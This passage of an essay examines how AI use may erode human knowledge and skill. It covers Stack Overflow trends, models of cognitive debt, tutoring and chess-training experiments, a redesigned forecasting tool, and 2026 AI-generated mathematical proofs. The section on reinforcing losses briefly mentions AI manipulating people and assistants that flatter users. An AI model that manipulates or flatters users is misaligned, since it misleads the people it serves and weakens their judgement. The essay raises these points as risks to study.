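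People seem to be asking fewer hard questions in public, though easy questions have declined more. In a sample of questions about Python, the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 6.7 per cent, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes. But people now post only about 20 questions for every 100 that the old trend predicted. About 11 of those 20 are advanced, compared with about 15 of the predicted 100. This calculation is rough because it combines shares for Python with a total for all 30 programming languages.

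Researchers disagree about how much of the wider decline in asking for help online is due to AI. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on matters such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby communities, and the data ruled out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. The same comparison on 66 earlier dates showed that posting trends in different types of community had already been diverging fast enough to produce every effect that other researchers had reported.

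This is good reason to distrust the smaller estimates, including the early ones for Stack Overflow. But drift is unlikely to explain the 80 per cent decline. Han and colleagues had already allowed for the site's earlier trend. Even an extra decline of 18 per cent a year, the rate at which one group of Reddit communities was shrinking before ChatGPT, would amount to only 45 per cent after three years. AI can also answer programming questions more easily than many of the questions people bring to Reddit.

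The people who answer questions on Stack Overflow have also changed. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) found that regular answerers wrote fewer answers in the year after ChatGPT's release. People who had mostly asked questions began to answer more, and their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's, but askers accepted a smaller share of them than before. Kim and colleagues also note that private conversations with AI leave no public archive and that no community checks them for mistakes.

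The evidence from Wikipedia points the same way but is weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues cite their own research with Lyu and others, which found that people read and wrote articles less in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Ibrahim and Zaki describe the effects on contributions as bounded.

None of this measures how much knowledge is publicly available. Another repeated question about sorting a list adds nothing new, and the old answers are still online. The loss would come later, when software changes and fewer people record what they learn about it. Researchers could test for this by checking how often new software problems get a correct public explanation within, say, six months, and whether those explanations take longer to appear than they used to.

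### Debt that people notice only in a crisis

Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, presents a different economic model, in which the danger is a sudden crisis. Cognitive capital is people's ability to reason and check things without AI. Cognitive debt is the accumulated work that they produced with AI and could not reproduce, verify or correct themselves. Each year the two change as follows:

next capital = (1 − the rate of forgetting) × capital + learning from unaided work + practice

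next debt = (1 + the interest rate) × debt + new debt from using AI − what practice repays

Debt grows over time because existing gaps in understanding make later learning harder. In normal times, debt does not reduce people's output, which is their capital multiplied by a boost from AI. When the AI fails or cannot do the task, output falls in proportion to the debt.

Meng borrows from the economist Hyman Minsky, who argued that people are drawn into dangerous borrowing during quiet years. People in the model judge the risk of failure by how often they have seen failures. If they first estimate the risk at 30 per cent and lower their estimate by a tenth every quiet year, they put it at about 10 per cent after ten years. They use more AI as their fear subsides, so debt grows relative to capital and a crisis becomes more likely. In a crisis, pressure to keep up output can lead them to use more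 AI to repair the AI's mistakes.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which collects software practitioners' views, gives some support to the idea that people discover gaps in their understanding too late. It reports that such a gap may go unnoticed until someone has to change a program or deal with an incident. Some of the practitioners regard this as an old engineering failure that AI makes worse. Engineers may blame messy code when the real problem is that nobody understands it.

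Meng's stronger conclusions depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that debt grows faster than capital fades, and the proof that debt keeps outgrowing capital in quiet times leaves out the practice that would reduce it. Meng also assumes that AI gets worse as people use it more, but AI systems have so far improved as their use has grown. The false sense of security depends on people learning only from past crises, when they could learn more from regular tests without AI.

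Meng proposes professional examinations without AI and a tax on AI use, at a rate that rises as debt builds up. Unlike blurred advice, a tax would at least let a patient with a rare illness pay for the best available answer. But Meng wants to tax only AI use that replaces thinking, and a tax office cannot easily tell whether someone asked a chatbot for an answer or a lesson.

### When losses reinforce one another

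Both economic models leave out deception. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways in which AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs. AI can manipulate people, people can hand over so much thinking that their own abilities decline, and people and AI systems can learn from each other's output in a feedback loop that narrows the range of ideas. Yang and colleagues argue that these probably amplify one another. For example, people who have stopped checking claims are easier to manipulate, and if they repeat what they were told, later AI systems may learn it from them.

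*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* uses "knowledge collapse" for a different problem than Acemoglu and colleagues do, in which AI output clusters around the most common views and rarer knowledge drops out of circulation. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) accepts that AI makes specialised knowledge more uniform, but argues that this also helps people connect fields that used to be separate. Both effects could occur together, since a biologist may find it easier to use economics while economists' knowledge becomes more uniform.

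Forethought argues that good thinking reinforces itself, as bad thinking does, and gives the Scientific Revolution as an example. The model of knowledge collapse works similarly, since a large stock of knowledge encourages the learning that maintains it. Forethought adds two feedback loops specific to AI. AI output becomes training data for later systems, so both accuracy and errors can carry over. Early systems also shape what users expect, and therefore what developers can sell. If people get used to assistants that flatter them, few may buy a more honest one.

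In the past, according to Forethought, the effort needed to sustain such loops helped to limit them. A government that wanted to distort what its citizens believed needed many willing helpers, and greater distortion provoked more opposition and left fewer people willing to help. AI could do the helpers' work instead. This resembles the gradual disempowerment argument that rulers have less reason to serve people whose labour they no longer need. Forethought's historical examples show that such loops can happen, but not how often they start and then die out, so we cannot use them to estimate how likely AI is to start one.

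## Tools designed to leave people more able

Economists who worry about lost knowledge propose taxing AI use or making AI advice vaguer. Designers could instead build tools that people learn from while using them.

A tool designed to leave people more able should be judged by how well they work once it is gone. If they are as capable as people who never had the tool, it has done no harm, but it has built ability only if they are more capable, which is harder to achieve.

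Designers also have to decide how much help to give, a problem that education researchers call the assistance dilemma. People with too little help get stuck. But as *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) explains, effort that makes people do worse at first can help them remember what they learn and apply it elsewhere.

### Hints in place of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) compared two AI tools with ordinary practice at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly a thousand students took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on their own, and then they sat an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

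During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had a chatbot running on GPT-4 that would give them an answer if they asked for one. The rest had a tutoring version of the same chatbot. Its instructions contained the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told it to give hints without giving away the answer. Average scores out of 100, after allowing for students' earlier grades, were roughly:

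| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutoring version | 65 | 32 |

The hints prevented the harm that the ordinary chatbot did. Students with the tutoring version did far better in practice than students with only a textbook, but they learned no more. The estimated effect on exam scores is fairly precise, with a plausible range from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2.

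The tutoring version had the right answers and withheld them from students, so either difference could explain its better results. When the researchers sent the ordinary chatbot the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51 per cent of the time. If its mistakes had caused the harm, students should have done noticeably worse on the exam questions whose practice versions it most often got wrong. They did only slightly worse on those, if at all, so copying answers is the more likely cause. This fits Liu's finding that people who asked a chatbot for hints later did about as well as people who never had one. The exam results also suggest that a more accurate chatbot would have done just as much harm.

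The tutoring version took more work to prepare, because teachers had to supply solutions and typical mistakes for each of the 57 practice problems. They could not do this for a question that no one has answered yet. Students were also poor judges of what they had gained. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version thought it had improved their exam performance. Students' opinions of which tool helped most are therefore a weak basis for a school's choice between them.

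### Who decides when help comes

Hints are less useful if people can get the answer by pressing a button. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested this with a 12-week chess training programme for more than 200 members of chess clubs. The app they built, described in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, alerted players at important moments that there was an excellent move to find, without showing it. After they moved, it confirmed their choice or showed and explained the move they had missed. Some randomly chosen players also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted.

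In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that players without the button improved by 64 per cent, and those with it by only 30 per cent. Players with the button asked for about five moves per game in the first week and eleven by the last. They did better in training games at first, but the players without the button eventually caught up. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the difference in unaided play was still there weeks after training ended.

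Players knew they were overusing the button, and one remarked that it would not help against human opponents. Glessmer (2026) notes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that when the researchers asked players with the button what training they would choose next time, the largest group, 40 per cent, chose to have no tips.

Players with the button also played 24 per cent fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing fewer of them would alone have cut a 64 per cent gain to about 49 per cent. On that rough assumption, a little under half of the gap came from playing fewer games and the rest from learning less from each game.

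Asking for help did the most harm in positions that were hard for a player but within reach, and little harm in positions that were trivial or far too difficult. Designers could therefore give help freely on most problems, provided they can tell which ones a particular user is ready to learn from. Highly motivated players lost less than others, but skilled players fell into the habit of asking for help as readily as beginners, so an experienced official might too.

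According to Glessmer, both groups improved more than club members who did not use the app, but this comparison is weaker because players chose whether to take part. Glessmer also points out that chess is unusual in having a clearly correct answer that leads to a clear win. A ministry's AI adviser can rarely offer such a tempting answer.

A designer who wants to keep the button could discourage its use with a delay or a penalty. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked a simulated AI assistant for help more often when the penalty for asking was smaller. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Hamsa Bastani suggests a 30-second wait before each hint or a limit on requests per session, but the chess study tested neither.

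### Asking for the user's judgement first

Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, argue that an AI system's interpretation is most likely to displace people's own when it arrives early, while their thinking is still vague. An investigator shown a neat theory of a crime may start to interpret every clue in light of it. Cheng and Houben base this on research into how people influence one another and have not tested it with AI.

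In the best-known test of the approach, in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had about 200 people choose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in meals. An AI system made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some people saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others had to decide first, wait, or ask for the suggestion. People accepted wrong suggestions less often when the design made them stop and think, but they tended to like the most effective designs least.

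That experiment measured whether people relied on bad advice. In 2022, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina published three experiments that tested whether people learned from making similar nutritional choices with an AI system's help. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better choices but learned nothing, even if they had first chosen on their own. They learned only when the system gave an explanation without a recommendation, so they had to draw their own conclusion.

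Even when a design asks for the user's answer first, people may simply accept the correct answer once it appears and pay little attention to the reasons. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) cites a newer experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which a system adjusted its help to improve both decisions and learning. The system improved decisions more consistently than learning.

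### Tutors that raised learning

In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues at Harvard report that an AI tutor taught students more than a good class did, and in less time. One week, half of the 194 introductory physics students learned a topic in class while the others learned it from the tutor, and the next week they swapped. Average scores on the test after the lesson were 4.4 with the tutor and 3.6 in class. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), students gained about twice as much with the tutor, which implies that their average score before the lesson was about 2.8.

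KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that the instructors gave the tutor the correct solutions and told it to write no more than a few sentences at once, reveal one step at a time, and encourage students to try a problem before it showed them the answer. Students worked through the same activities as in class.

The experiment covered two lessons, on surface tension and fluid flow, and students took the test immediately afterwards, so it did not measure how much they remembered a month later. The Harvard students also used the tutor in scheduled sessions that staff supervised over Zoom. Unsupervised, they might have used it less or opened an ordinary chatbot in another window.

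Bastani's tutoring version also gave hints and had the answers, yet its users learned no more than other students. The results may differ because Harvard's tutor introduced new material, whereas the Turkish students were practising something a teacher had just reviewed. Kestin thinks AI is better at introducing material because that requires less knowledge of the individual student. When he tried the tutor with homework, it seemed to help with basic problems but not advanced ones.

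Other results are encouraging, though mostly about short-term learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people studied mathematics, and those who got hints from ChatGPT gained 17 per cent, against 1.85 per cent for those with no help. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a review of training in simulated surgery, found no difference between the two on one measure of skill. AI tutoring did slightly better on another, but a single study with critical flaws supplied about 80 per cent of the weight. Trainees with AI tutors also seemed to find the training more distracting.

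AI companies now offer something similar to everyone. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini the following month. Both ask the student questions and work through a problem in steps. Few independent trials have tested these modes. The Harvard results may not carry over to them, because a general study mode has no teacher's answer key and no one supervising the session. When OpenAI launched its mode, students could switch it off at any point in a conversation, so they were in much the same position as the chess players with the button.

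Microsoft's review of evidence for teachers (2025) notes that industry first explored these models mainly to raise productivity, while educators have different priorities. Better models may not close that gap. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools results from many studies, found no reliable difference in learning between platforms or between versions of ChatGPT, though it could have missed modest differences. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) concludes from earlier research that learning depends partly on how a person and an assistant divide the reasoning. A student can change that division in any mode by asking different questions.

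### Learning what only the machine has learned

These tutors all taught things people already understood. If an AI forecaster becomes better than any person, teaching people what only it has learned will be harder.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version could learn to use it from examples and it did not seem to come from the way people play. Then they turned each remaining pattern into a set of chess puzzles.

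Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points. With so few players and no control group, some of the improvement may be due to practice or luck. In the version published two years later, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

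The grandmasters solved new puzzles, which suggests that they could apply a pattern to similar cases. Explaining the pattern to a student would be harder, especially if it has no name.

The history of Go suggests that watching an AI perform well is not enough to improve people's own skill. According to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), professional players did not change how they played after seeing the moves that the program AlphaGo used to beat a top human player. Their decisions improved only when open-source programs let them see how an AI system evaluated alternative moves.

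Chess and Go are favourable cases because a program can generate any number of positions and almost always identify a better move. Researchers might similarly extract patterns from an AI forecaster and test them on past gas prices, but they could not confirm a pattern about economies run mostly by AI, however well people learned to apply it.

### Letting people catch up afterwards

All these designs slow people down, and a ministry sometimes needs an answer within the hour. Zhu and colleagues propose separating the work from the learning. In their example, an AI system repairs a fault in a computer service, automated checks confirm the repair, and it goes live at once. Meanwhile, an engineer reconstructs the fault in a separate copy of the system and tries other repairs. The engineer may add nothing to this repair, but has to reach an agreed level of understanding before making the next decision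 that depends on that understanding.

Their architecture has components for producing results, checking them, using them, and learning from them, connected by shared records. The records separately track whether a result has passed its checks, what evidence there is that particular people understand it, and which changes of goal someone has approved. An organisation therefore could not treat a verified finding as understood just because the paperwork was complete.

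If people need to understand the results, that can also change what the AI system investigates. Zhu and colleagues imagine a battery material that performs well within tested limits. Two explanations of how it wears out fit the data. An organisation interested only in performance could stop there. If its scientists had to understand the wear, they and the AI system would look for an experiment in which the two explanations predict different results.

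The proposal is a design with two imagined cases, and nobody has measured whether people learn more from it. Zhu and colleagues admit that organisations under pressure could postpone the learning indefinitely. They recommend making someone responsible for it and deciding in advance what counts as finished. They also note that exercises go out of date as the real system changes, so the ministry would have to pay for upkeep as well as officials' time.

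### A forecasting tool, redesigned

These results suggest a different version of Forethought's forecaster. Suppose that on 1 November an official asks whether the country's gas stores will be less than 40 per cent full on 1 February.

1. The tool asks for the official's own probability and a sentence on what would change it. The official says 20 per cent.
2. It shows comparable past cases, with a link to the source of each. In 6 of the 15 winters that began with similar stores, they fell below 40 per cent. The official moves to 30 per cent.
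3. It describes the main disagreement between forecasts without saying which side is right. Here, forecasts differ over whether tankers of liquefied gas will go to Asia if the winter there is cold. The official thinks this likely and moves to 40 per cent.
4. Only now does the tool reveal its own number, 45 per cent, and its reasons. The official can revise once more or stay at 40.
5. In February, the tool scores every estimate.

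The tool shows the past cases and the disagreement before its number because of Gajos and Mamykina's result. If the number appeared right after the official's first guess, the official might adopt it and skip the rest. The disagreement works like the alert in the chess app, which showed players where to think without suggesting a move.

The Brier scores, where lower is better, would be:

| Estimate | Probability | Score if stores fall below 40% | Score if they do not |
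|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| After past cases | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| After the disagreement | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Tool | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

One winter is too little to judge by, since the first guess will score best of the four if the stores hold up. Averages over many questions are more useful. If the official's first guesses improve over a year relative to the tool's forecasts on the same questions, the official is probably learning. If the forecasts always improve most after the official sees past cases, the official should make a habit of looking for such cases first.

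On one question in five, chosen at random, the tool gives no help until after the event. Officials also make a first guess without help on the other questions, but they may not try very hard when they know help is coming. If their answers to the questions without help are much better than their first guesses on the rest, those first guesses are probably careless.

The extra steps take time. If the ordinary tool takes one minute per question and the redesigned one takes ten, an official with 200 questions a year spends another 30 hours on them. Using the redesigned tool for only 40 questions cuts the extra time to 6 hours. Those 40 should be hard but within the official's reach, and on subjects the official needs to understand. For urgent questions, the ministry could use the tool's number immediately and later give the same question to an official who has not seen the number.

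### A trial of the redesign

To test whether this works, researchers could randomly assign 300 government analysts to three groups. The first would use the redesigned forecaster for six months. The second would use the ordinary version, which answers immediately. The third would forecast without AI but could look up past cases and would see their own scores. All three would then forecast the same new questions without AI, and again three months later.

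The main result would be the average Brier score on the new questions. If people's averages varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, the number needed in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02 would be

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 98.

The study should include at least fifty questions on unrelated subjects, so that a single surprise could not decide the result. People can become better calibrated without understanding more, so analysts would also answer questions about what would follow if one fact changed and look for errors that the researchers had planted in forecasts.

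If users of the redesigned tool beat users of the ordinary one, the redesign does less harm. It builds ability only if they also beat the group without AI, which users of Bastani's tutoring version did not do. Researchers should count everyone who started, including people who gave up on the slower tool, because otherwise a design that teaches only its most patient users would look better than it is. They should also compare accuracy while people have the tools, to show how much accuracy the ministry would lose in the meantime.

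### Whether anyone would choose it

Evidence that a slower tool leaves people more able would not make them want to use it. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a researcher who chooses between a project that pays off now and one that pays more later. In the model, AI help makes success more likely for someone with little skill but prevents them from learning by doing. If AI is tempting and resisting it takes effort, having it available can leave the researcher worse off even if they never use it. If resisting took no effort, they could ignore AI and be no worse off. The model also allows AI to increase the skill people acquire, so easy help need not always displace learning.

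The chess players' answers suggest a partial remedy. Many people who would press the button during a game would prefer before the game not to have one. A tool could let users choose its slower version for the next month and make that choice hard to reverse when they are busy. An employer could also make the slower version the default for trainees. People who see no reason to learn a subject would still choose the quick version, and for many subjects that would be the right choice.

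Companies have a similar problem, because buyers can easily see that a tool saves time but may never find out whether it teaches anything. But companies don't always benefit from selling the easiest tool. The chess players with less help trained more, so a company that sells training by subscription might benefit from leaving the button out. A company that sells quick forecasts to ministries has less reason to make each forecast take ten minutes.

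A tutor can also teach its own mistakes. Bastani's tutoring version and the Harvard tutor both had answer keys, which do not exist for most questions people would ask an AI forecaster. Showing the past cases helps, since an official can notice that six of the fifteen winters came before the country built its import terminal. But people who learn forecasting from one tool may also acquire its blind spots. They would then forecast better on their own but still be poor at catching the tool's mistakes, as a second AI system with the same blind spots would be. The planted errors in the trial should therefore include some that the tool tends to make, and trainees should learn some cases from people or other sources.

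In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought expects building such tools to become the easy part. Two years before the paper, the main constraint was the quality of the underlying models. By 2026, the constraint was more often that nobody had put in the work to build good tools on top of them. Forethought expects AI to take over that work, letting anyone with enough computing power build strong tools quickly. The hard parts would then be getting people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools are accurate on questions where accuracy is difficult to check.

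Forethought is fairly optimistic about forecasting, because forecasts can be checked against events and a good public record should persuade people to adopt a tool. But that record measures the tool's accuracy, not what its users have learned. The redesigned forecaster and the ordinary one produce the same number, so their records could be identical, and a ministry comparing them would see only that one was slower.

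Someone would have to publish a second figure showing how well people forecast after six months with each tool. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could focus on public evaluations, which may cost less than building tools and could push larger companies to improve theirs. It also recommends starting early on work that has to happen at human speed, such as trials of learning. An AI system might design a hundred forecasting tutors overnight, but measuring what people learn from one over six months would still take six months.

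## Choosing what people must still understand

A six-month trial could show whether a tool teaches officials to forecast gas prices, but no ministry could train its staff in every subject its AI systems cover. People have always relied on things they don't understand. A society can still choose which subjects some of its members must understand, however good AI becomes, and worry less about the rest.

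### A test for handing work to AI

Heidari and Mohseni propose a test for scientific research. Researchers should hand a task to AI only if two things remain true afterwards:

- The scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so. Heidari and Mohseni call this human understanding.
- Accountable people still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes. They call this human direction.

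Public institutions and affected communities decide the goals, priorities and uses of research. Researchers decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations, and answer to their colleagues for those decisions. Both groups share some choices, such as how much evidence is enough when a mistake would have serious consequences.

The test assumes that AI is already better than people at the core tasks of science, so it still applies as models improve. Whether a task passes depends largely on where people's understanding comes from. Checking passes most easily because the researchers already understand the work. For example, AI can verify a proof that a mathematician wrote, or trace every quotation in a report back to the original interview. AI can also correct a mislabelled axis, but if it corrects an error that changes the result, the researchers have to understand what went wrong to defend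 their claim. Interpretation has to stay with people because researchers come to understand results by working out what they mean.

Even if every researcher followed the test, AI could still verify findings faster than people can understand them. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for findings that are verified but not understood:

1. Anyone who publishes an AI-found result states whether any human can explain why it holds.
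2. Anyone whose argument relies on a result that nobody understands says so.
3. Funders pay for the work of explaining such results, and institutions credit it as research.
4. That work begins with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect what people should aim for.

These rules let people use a finding before anyone understands it. A separate exception covers emergencies in which researchers should skip understanding during the research, for example by leaving both the experiments and their interpretation to AI because a faster result would save many lives. The stakes must be exceptional, and the people affected or their legitimate representatives must approve the exception democratically. Researchers must disclose the exception, and the results get priority for later study. Humans continue to direct the research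 throughout.

Democratic approval may be hardest to get in an emergency, when people need it most, because a vote can take longer than the research. A parliament could agree in advance which kinds of emergency qualify and when each exemption expires. It is also unclear how much people can still direct research once they have given up understanding it. They can insist that a vaccine be safe for children, but they cannot choose between two designs for reasons of their own.

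### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians faced these questions early because AI companies can train models on proofs that computers check.

In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of June 2026, before the largest results arrived, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) described what mathematicians stood to lose. They wrote that a proof gives people certainty that a statement is true and an understanding of why, and that nobody should in principle need proprietary knowledge or equipment to follow it. They feared that researchers would choose questions because AI could answer them, and that automation might permanently destroy some of the field's broader understanding. They recommended that authors disclose their tools and keep sole responsibility for correctness, and that mathematical organisations consider requiring human descriptions of the central arguments AI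 finds. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

Mathematicians can enforce such norms on one another through journals and appointments, but they have little influence over companies. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. Two weeks later, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting, but said it was "not written for humans".

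A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the computer-checked version of the proof did not match the paper. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the checked version solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, someone who studies the paper to learn why the checked proof works is studying a different argument.

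The largest release came on 6 October. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company supplied versions of many but not all of the proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. One result was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. In Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says it would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal".

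The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The three were among those without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Machine checking was therefore useful, but it did not make the papers readable. A senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems said that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

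Others objected to how OpenAI handled the release. According to TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*, the Association for Human Mathematics called it "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, shared the statement.

OpenAI had taken some advice beforehand from AGMAI, an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group treated papers that a human fully understands differently from papers that nobody understands yet. For the second kind, it asked companies to rewrite the proofs in ordinary mathematical style, cite earlier work, publish the prompts, and say how many comparable problems the model had failed to solve. It also wanted companies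 to pay for the work of understanding but let existing non-profit institutions decide who gets the money. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, along with figures on the problems it had attempted, and promised to fund workshops and conferences. AGMAI had also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, but OpenAI said it would continue.

If one expert needed a month to understand each of the 372 groups of results well enough to teach it, the whole release would take 31 years of work. That is not much when divided among the world's mathematicians, but a release of the same size every month would keep 372 experts busy full time, and only a few people know enough about any one of these subjects to help.

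### From proofs to explanations

The Jacobian conjecture shows how quickly people can begin to make sense of an AI result. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map can be reversed nearby. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed.

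In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional map, found with the AI model Claude Fable, that breaks this rule. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the counterexample with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), and other verifications appeared on the day of the announcement. The next day, Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. He started with the conjecture and how its condition relates to reversibility near a point.

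A proof checker can confirm that the map is a counterexample without explaining how anyone could have thought of it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show that some simple properties account for which combinations of variables appear in the map, but they could not explain the coefficients. People can teach this partial explanation to students and try it on other maps, so the counterexample is partly understood.

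The Exponential Time Hypothesis held, roughly, that for some problems computers can do little better than try nearly every possible answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on 26 October. OpenAI asked two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, to lead a group to examine and explain its result. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the company would claim no academic credit, and group members would get credit for their explanations. This is close to Heidari and Mohseni's third rule. OpenAI also published the model's output, so anyone could work on it.

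Hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis. Because computer scientists usually say when a theorem depends on an unproved assumption, they could tell which results had lost their support. Heidari and Mohseni's second rule would extend that habit to verified findings that nobody understands.

OpenAI handled its physics result differently. It gave a 1,147-page proof about quantum field theory to five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. While the proof stayed private, nobody else could start simplifying it. Selecting reviewers in advance also gives some researchers earlier access than others. Mathematical advisers had advised companies against this for that reason a day before the announcement, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

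The Jacobian counterexample suggests that human understanding can begin to catch up in favourable conditions. The counterexample was short, whereas mathematicians had learned little from the Navier–Stokes proof after two weeks. Computer-checked proofs also assured experts that they would not spend their effort on an argument that later turned out to be wrong. Mathematicians also have time, because a theorem stays true while they work on it. By contrast, an official who understands a winter electricity forecast only in May is too late for the decision it was meant to inform, though the lesson may help next year.

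The explainers also learned their trade before AI could do it. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said that the same researchers used to solve problems and explain the solutions, but that AI may now do most of the solving. He was not confident that people would keep doing the explaining for long. AI that explained its results well would help people's understanding catch up, provided they still learned enough to follow the explanations. Jeannot worries that universities will have less reason to train such people if AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October recommended that universities and funders give priority to training students and early-career researchers, and that academic rewards change as the relative value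 of different kinds of work changes.

### The test in a government office

Heidari and Mohseni wrote their test for scientists, but a ministry that uses AI forecasts and briefings can adapt it. For the ministry responsible for electricity, it might work out as follows:

| Task | Can AI do it? | What people must still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Check figures and trace their sources | Yes | Say what each figure measures |
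| Polish a briefing that an official has drafted | Yes | Defend every claim, including any that AI added |
| Forecast next week's demand | Yes | Make a usable forecast without AI, in at least one team |
| Forecast winter shortages | Yes, if an official can defend the forecast | Explain its main assumptions and what would change it |
| Decide what the forecast means for policy | AI can suggest readings, but officials decide | Give their own interpretation and answer for it |
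| Decide how much risk of a power cut is acceptable | AI can report what people want, but ministers decide | Give reasons that the public can dispute |

The minister should be able to say why the government bought extra gas, what the alternatives were, and what would have changed the decision, but does not have to know how the forecasting system works. A named official should be able to explain the forecast without AI and have real authority to reject it. Someone outside the ministry, perhaps an adviser to a parliamentary committee, should know enough to challenge them both. Otherwise the only people able to question the system would be those who had chosen to rely on it.

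Sometimes no official will be able to explain a forecast that has a good record. Under the four rules, the ministry could still use it, but the briefing would have to include a warning such as "nobody in this department can explain why the model predicts shortages in March". If the finance ministry based a budget on the forecast, it would repeat the warning. If officials had 60 such forecasts a year but time to investigate only six, they would start with those behind decisions that are hard to undo, such as closing a power station. They might never investigate a forecast of visits to the ministry's website, because a mistake would do little harm and soon be obvious.

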